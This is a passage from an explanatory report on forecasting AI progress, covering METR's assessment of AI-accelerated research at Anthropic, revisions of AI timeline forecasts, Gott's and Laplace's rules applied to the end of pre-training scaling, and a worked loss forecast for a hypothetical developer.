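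This is strong evidence that something changed at Anthropic, but weaker evidence about why. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of rapid self-improvement who thinks the report "is missing too much". Anthropic's McCandlish agreed with many of the report's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

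There is also evidence against a strong feedback loop so far:

- Pachocki attributes only a smaller part of OpenAI's 2026 fall in loss to automation.
- When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Different choices in the analysis of Anthropic's scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Anthropic's staff used AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls they estimated that it made them up to 12 times as productive, yet the company's progress only about doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast.
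- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The loop could still strengthen later. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

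The choice between a weak and a strong loop hardly affects a short forecast. Take three simple assumptions about what happens after progress has reached twice its old rate. The table counts progress in years at the old rate:

| Assumption | Progress after 4 months | Progress after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| The pace returns to the old rate at once | 0.33 | 3 |
| It stays at twice the old rate | 0.67 | 6 |
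| It keeps doubling every year | 0.75 | 20 |

The measurements are so noisy that four months of data would hardly distinguish the second assumption from the third, but after three years the forecasts based on them differ by 14 years of progress.

If the rate did change in October 2025, most of the older record no longer helps to estimate it, so even a forecaster who correctly notices the change should expect larger errors than on an unbroken trend. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough estimate of the increase. If K is known, having one yearly change to work from instead of six raises the typical error by 12 per cent at four months and 63 per cent at three years.

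Even the current rate is disputed. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's estimates also changed quickly. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report. The document for the later Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR reached 1.9 by adding unreleased models, which outsiders could not have included.

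### How forecasts of capabilities have fared

Forecasters have made far more public predictions about capabilities than about loss. Many of them use METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In METR's 2025 paper, this horizon doubled every 207 days. METR's January 2026 table gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024.

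Starting from one hour, the slower rate gives 1.5 hours after four months and 39 hours after three years. The faster rate gives 2.6 hours and about 5,000 hours over the same periods, the latter being two and a half years of full-time work. The two rates come from different periods and versions of the test, so they don't contradict each other. But a forecaster had to choose one, and the choice changed a three-year forecast by a factor of about 130.

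A model's time horizon depends on the success rate required and on the tasks chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model at a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. A forecast that omits the success rate could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Ernest Davis object to the graph's vertical axis, the time tasks take people. One could assemble some word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and others that take them 20 minutes, and GPT-4 might get half of each set right. This is a good reason not to treat a horizon as a measure of general ability, but it is a weaker objection to comparing models on the same software tasks, as METR's trend does.

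Experts made these errors too. A panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 expected the best horizon at 80 per cent success to be near 3.4 hours at the end of the year. It had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May. Even at the old rate, doubling every 207 days, it would have reached almost 7 hours by the end of December. The panel was therefore either expecting a sharp slowdown or working from older results.

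The AI Futures Project's record is useful because the group has revised its forecasts more openly than most. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI taking over AI research in 2027, their most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. An important reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had started to accelerate two months before this revision.

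In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that would replace a company's software engineers had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their reasons included METR's revised time horizons and the results of newer models.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident. They had become dissatisfied with time horizons because nobody knows what horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

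METR's report appeared less than three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even their most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would choose over its entire human research staff, in 2027. Lifland's previous median was about 2030, so the report contributed heavily to a shift of about three years.

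Their methods for dating this milestone give different answers:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

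The dates span almost a year and a half, even though the same people produced them from largely the same evidence. The full model's date also moved later when they required the model to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. They had not determined why their August model failed, so the new version may have the same fault.

The *AI 2027* scenario now looks better on this measure than the more cautious model that replaced it. But this comparison depends on METR's guess about the share of progress due to AI, and a scenario can match one indicator and miss the rest. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting to the report. He observes that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when an event happens.

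### The case for a steady trend

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been steadier, rising 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. During that time, developers introduced reasoning models, moved compute between training stages and began to use AI heavily in their own research. If this pace continues, the best score will be 42 to 48 points higher in three years, a range that spans less than half a year of progress.

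An average over many benchmarks and several companies can be steadier than any of its parts, because another developer may take the lead when one stalls, and people work harder on the next method when one stops producing gains. This trend is therefore a good starting point for forecasting how capable the best model will be in a year. Thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one can argue that the rate never changed apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos.

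The record is short, however, and the steady stretch began with an acceleration that was absent from the earlier trend. Anthropic's version of the index also looks less steady. The scores that 机器之心 reports rose by about 16 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then by about 26 a year up to the unreleased model of November 2026. The acceleration is smaller when METR includes other developers, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

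The index is also a weak guide to the headroom of pre-training because its score rises when post-training improves, as it did between GPT-4o and o3. If pre-training leveled off while better reinforcement learning kept the index on its trend line, a forecaster who watched only the index would not notice.

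## How to state a forecast when the limit is unknown

A forecaster who cannot measure the limit of pre-training can still ask how much longer a trend of this age is likely to last. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a general method for such questions in *Nature* in 1993. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) restates the method and reports how well it has performed.

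Gott assumes that there is nothing special about the moment at which we look. We are then equally likely to be at any point in the trend's life, so there is a 50 per cent chance that we are in the middle half of it. At the start of the middle half, a quarter of the life has passed and the remainder is three times as long as the past. At the end, three quarters have passed and the remainder is a third as long. So there is a 50 per cent chance that the remaining life is between one third and three times the past life. In general,

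P(remaining life ≥ Y × past life) = 1 / (1 + Y)

Setting Y to 1/39 and 39 gives the 95 per cent range. To test it, Gott listed the 44 plays and musicals open in New York on the day his paper came out, and the 313 world leaders then in power. By 2007, 40 of the shows had closed, all within the range. The range also held for 295 of the 312 leaders whose cases he could settle, or about 95 per cent.

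We can apply the rule to pre-training by the calendar, starting in January 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. We can also apply it by compute, from GPT-3 (3.1e23 FLOP) to Grok 4 (5e26 FLOP):

| Clock | Past life | 50% range for the remaining life | The same range in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 6.9 years | 2.3 to 21 years | 2.3 to 21 |
| Training compute | 3.2 orders of magnitude | 1.1 to 9.6 orders of magnitude | 1.5 to 14, at fivefold growth a year |

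The answers differ because 3.2 orders of magnitude would take only 4.6 years at fivefold annual growth, but 6.9 years have passed. The conversion also assumes that compute keeps growing fivefold a year. If it grew 2.2-fold a year, as Nesov expects after 2028, the upper end would be 28 years away instead of 14.

Neither range is narrow enough to plan by. At the lower end of the compute range, the trend would end after about one more tenfold increase, and a developer should reconsider building its next data centre. At the upper end, the trend would continue to about 2e36 FLOP, ten million times the compute of the training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. This range has only a 50 per cent chance of containing the point where the trend ends, and the 95 per cent range runs from 0.08 to 125 orders of magnitude. The rule also covers any end to the trend, whether developers run out of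 money or the loss curve flattens.

### Gott's critics

The physicist Carlton Caves published the main criticism of the rule in 2000. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that the rule holds for something whose age we have not yet looked at, but that Gott uses it for things whose age he knows. Once we know the age, we should take our prior beliefs about the total lifespan, strike out the lifespans already ruled out and rescale the rest:

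P(remaining life ≥ Y × past life) = S((1 + Y) × a) / S(a)

Here a is the present age and S(x) is the prior probability of lasting at least as long as x. The formula rules out lifespans shorter than a, just as a developer's results rule out limits it has already passed but barely change its beliefs about distant ones. The formula agrees with Gott's rule only if S(x) is proportional to 1/x, a prior with no typical lifespan.

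Caves tested Gott's confidence in his rule by offering him a bet on dogs. Caves's colleagues owned 24 dogs, six of them more than ten years old. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 on each of the six that it would not, at odds of 2:1 in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and in 2008 Caves confirmed that all six had died. Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that his 95 per cent range should hold for at least 22 of the 24. He may well be right about the group, but a forecaster of pre-training has one trend of known age, which is the situation Caves describes.

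Gott's better reply applies when we know only the age. He says a typical lifespan may exist, but he does not know it, so he uses a prior that does not assume one. He cites Monton and Kierland's example of an astronaut who lands on a planet of geysers, each with a clock showing how long it has been erupting. It seems reasonable to expect a geyser that started ten minutes ago to stop sooner than one that started ten years ago. Caves also accepts the rule when nobody can identify a relevant time scale. For pre-training we can identify several, including those set by the stock of text, the growth in chip production and the time needed to build a power supply.

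Gott's own forecast for Bill Clinton shows how much such knowledge helps. Clinton had been president for 127 days when the 1993 paper appeared, and he left office 2,795 days later:

| Information used | 95% range for Clinton's remaining days in office |
|---|---|
| Time in office so far | 3 to 4,953 |
| Terms of earlier presidents | 72 to 4,295 |
| Election dates, the two-term limit, and past rates of re-election, death and removal | 226 to 2,796 |

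All three ranges turned out to be right, but the last is the narrowest because it uses the rules that end a presidency.

Gott does not apply his rule at weddings, because guests come to see the beginning of a marriage and so do not observe it at a random time. The moment when people ask about the end of scaling may not be random either, since they tend to ask after a disappointing model or a sudden jump.

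### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that counts successes instead of age. If n scale-ups have all avoided a plateau, the next one will avoid it with probability

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule of succession assumes that trials are independent and that, before the first trial, every possible success rate is equally likely (Zabell, 1989). GPT-3 and Grok 4 are about three tenfold steps in training compute apart. If all three steps count as successes, the next would succeed with probability 4/5, or 80 per cent. The chance that the next three all succeed would be 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7, or 57 per cent.

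If we count the same three tenfold steps as ten doublings, however, the chance of ten more successful doublings is 11/21, or 52 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate the problem with two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives another quiet decade a probability of 2/3. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. To remove the dependence on the unit, Sevilla and Erdil recommend

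P(no plateau over a further t) = 1 / (1 + t/T)

where T is the length of the record. This is Gott's rule again, with t/T in place of Y. Their version makes it irrelevant whether we count tenfold steps or doublings, but it does not tell us whether to count compute or years. That choice can matter a great deal. In a forecast of AGI by 2036, Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, got a central estimate of 4 per cent when he counted calendar years, 8 per cent with researcher-years and 15 per cent with growth in compute.

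Davidson's main complaint is that Laplace's rule gives the event an even chance of happening on the very first trial. Applied to pre-training, it would have given the first scale-up ever tried a 50 per cent chance of hitting a plateau. He sets the first-trial probability by judgement instead, using comparable cases. In a simple version of his method, if the event had a chance of 1 in X on the first trial, its chance after n trials without it is 1 / (X + n). With tenfold steps as the trials, the chance of a plateau at the next step is:

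| Assumed chance at the first step | Three steps so far, from GPT-3 | Seven steps so far, from GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 1 in 50 | 1.9% | 1.8% |

Where the record starts makes a large difference only in the first row. Davidson likewise found that it mattered little in most cases once he had fixed the first-trial probability. That probability matters far more, changing the answer tenfold in the middle column. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a LessWrong post, argues that the rule nearly always exaggerates the chance of something unprecedented because it leaves out what we knew at the start.

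Successive training runs are also not independent. They share engineers, code and text, and each developer keeps what worked last time. A loss floor is a fixed place on the curve, so it does not pose a fresh risk at every step as a coin toss would. One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* thinks the whole method is useless because the idea of a "first trial" is so unclear. Davidson replies that the trials need not be taken literally. He sees them as a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort a goal might require, and says other methods would give similar results with similar inputs. This defence is reasonable, but it means the answer comes mostly from the prior, as Caves says of Gott's rule.

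These rules are still useful as a check. Depending on the assumptions, they give a 2 to 24 per cent chance of a plateau within the next tenfold increase. A forecaster whose estimate is far outside that range, such as 0.1 or 60 per cent, should be able to name the evidence for it.

### How official assessments state the range

Governments and their advisers usually describe scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, concludes that progress between now and 2030 could plausibly "slow or plateau", continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically". The report draws on *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, work for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), whose four scenarios are that progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins,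 capabilities plateau and AI remains unreliable in the first scenario, while in the last it matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks in remote work.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios, grouped by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. An earlier edition, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, says that such scenarios "are not predictions". The scenarios help officials find policies that would work in a range of futures.

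All of these ranges describe AI as a whole, which could keep improving through post-training even after pre-training stalls. A list of plausible outcomes is also less useful to a developer deciding how much to spend, who needs to know how likely each one is, and words such as "possible" are too vague for that. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian that there is a "clear possibility" of hitting a wall, but also called a stall "a minority scenario" (Landymore, *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*). Readers could take these phrases to mean a probability of 5 per cent or 40 per cent.

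### A worked forecast

As of December 2026, a hypothetical developer's largest run used 5e26 FLOP and reached a loss of 1.951 on a fixed test text. The two invented curves used earlier, with floors of 1.7 and 1.5, fit its results equally well. A usable forecast for this developer needs a near-term estimate of the loss, a range for the compute the developer could obtain, several scenarios for the floor, and a statement of the recipe that each figure assumes.

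The developer considers compute growth of 2.2-fold and fivefold a year. Three years of fivefold growth would allow a run of about 6e28 FLOP, slightly below Nesov's estimate for the largest 2029 models. The developer also considers keeping the current recipe or finding improvements that triple the effectiveness of each operation every year.

The scenarios for the floor carry probabilities that are openly judgements:

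- Early plateau, 10 per cent. No recipe gets the loss below 1.878, the level that curve 1 reaches with ten times the current compute. The figure is close to the 7.7 per cent in the table above and half of what Laplace's rule gives.
- A floor of about 1.7, 40 per cent.
- A floor of about 1.5, 40 per cent. The two main scenarios get equal shares because the developer's results cannot tell them apart.
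- Something not on the list, 10 per cent. Forecasters at the end of 2025 would have needed this for OpenAI's losses in 2026.

The first three scenarios imply these losses:

| Date and conditions | Growth in effective compute | Early plateau | Floor 1.7 | Floor 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four months, fivefold annual growth, same recipe | 1.7× | 1.932 | 1.932 | 1.926 |
| One year, 2.2-fold growth, same recipe | 2.2× | 1.923 | 1.923 | 1.915 |
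| One year, fivefold growth, same recipe | 5× | 1.897 | 1.897 | 1.880 |
| One year, fivefold growth, better recipe | 15× | 1.878 | 1.867 | 1.838 |
| Three years, 2.2-fold growth, same recipe | 11× | 1.878 | 1.876 | 1.851 |
| Three years, fivefold growth, same recipe | 125× | 1.878 | 1.822 | 1.770 |
| Three years, fivefold growth, better recipe | 3,400× | 1.878 | 1.774 | 1.690 |

**Four months (April 2027).** With the current recipe and 1.7 times the compute, the loss will be about 1.93, with an 80 per cent range of 1.92 to 1.94. The range assumes that four out of five of the developer's past ladder forecasts were within 0.01 nats of the actual loss. The whole range is below the present loss of 1.951, so the forecast predicts an improvement. The scenarios hardly affect this forecast.

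At the one-year horizon (December 2027), the loss will be between 1.86 and 1.92 if compute grows fivefold and the recipe stays the same. With the better recipe, it will be between 1.82 and 1.90. If compute grows only 2.2-fold and the recipe does not improve, it will be between 1.90 and 1.94. These ranges extend about 0.02 nats on either side of the curves, because typical errors nearly double between four months and a year even when the trend is steady.

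**Three years (December 2029).** The developer forecasts the loss by scenario, without a single expected value. It gives a 10 per cent chance that the loss has levelled off near 1.88, a 40 per cent chance that it follows the curve with a floor of 1.7 and lies between 1.77 and 1.88, and a 40 per cent chance that it follows the other curve and lies between 1.69 and 1.85. The remaining 10 per cent is for an unlisted scenario and has no range. If effective compute has grown at least a hundredfold, the chance of a plateau by then (a gain below 0.02 nats per tenfold increase, as before) is about 15 per cent, which is the 10 per cent for an early plateau plus half of the 10 per cent for the unlisted scenario.

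A colleague who gave the early plateau a 30 per cent chance instead of 10 would make almost the same forecast for April 2027, but would put the chance of a plateau by 2029 more than twice as high. The two forecasters could therefore agree about the next run but disagree about whether to sign a ten-year power contract.

The developer can also use the conditions to work out why a forecast failed. Suppose the loss in December 2027 is 1.93. If compute grew only 2.2-fold, the scaling curve was accurate and the developer overestimated its supply of chips. If compute grew fivefold, the forecast of the loss itself was wrong. To make this comparison fair, the developer should fix the test text, the tokenizer and the definition of a plateau in advance.

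### Observations that should change the forecast

*How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a forum post, argues that people who came to expect AGI sooner because scaling worked should expect it later if they now believe scaling has stalled. That is sound. The post also claims the two shifts should be the same size, but Bayes' rule requires only that the possible shifts average to zero when weighted by how likely each result is.

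Suppose the developer gives the early plateau a 10 per cent probability and then makes a run large enough to reveal it. The run has a 90 per cent chance of missing its forecast if the plateau is real, and a 5 per cent chance of missing it because of a fault if the plateau is not. A run that meets its forecast lowers the probability of the plateau from 10 to about 1 per cent, while a miss raises it to 67 per cent. If faults cause misses 30 per cent of the time, a miss raises it only to 25 per cent. Engineers should therefore rule out a fault before they treat any of the following observations as a sign of a limit.

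**Large runs repeatedly miss their ladder's prediction.** This may happen because the training settings did not transfer to the new size. Engineers can check by training a model of intermediate size and retuning its learning rate. If that closes the gap, the misses are weak evidence of a limit. Several misses with separately tuned recipes add a lot of evidence, but a second miss caused by the same fault adds almost none. Outsiders do not know whether GPT-4.5 missed its ladder's prediction. One commenter under the forum post says that the effect of a threefold increase in compute is a poor guide to the effect of a 120-fold increase.

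**The fitted exponent shrinks as larger runs are added.** If the formula has no floor, this happens even when the true exponent is constant. On curve 1, whose true exponent is 0.15, a power law fitted without a floor has an exponent of 0.044 between C = 1 and C = 100, and 0.026 between C = 100 and C = 10,000. The developer should therefore refit with a floor and check that poorly tuned small models have not made the early part of the curve too steep. If the exponent of the reducible loss still falls with each larger run, the scenarios with high floors deserve more weight.

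**Several developers miss at the same scale.** This would be strong evidence of a limit if the failures were independent, but developers copy each other's methods, buy the same chips and collect text from the same web, so a shared method could fail for all of them at once. At least one of the developers should therefore be using different methods and text. The misses should also be measured against ladder forecasts rather than hopes for a product, because the three developers whose models reportedly disappointed in late 2024 all went on to release much better ones. If only the developers short of new text miss, the limit lies in the supply of data.

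**Gains vanish when the recipe changes.** Suppose ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.05 nats with the old recipe but by only 0.01 with a new one, and both recipes level off at about the same loss. A fault in one recipe is unlikely to make it stop at the same loss as the other, so the text itself probably sets the floor. But engineers may have tuned the new recipe only on small models, and its advantage there can fade at larger sizes. They should retune it on a larger model and test it with more unique text. If very different recipes still stop at the same loss, the developer should move most of its probability to the early-plateau scenario.
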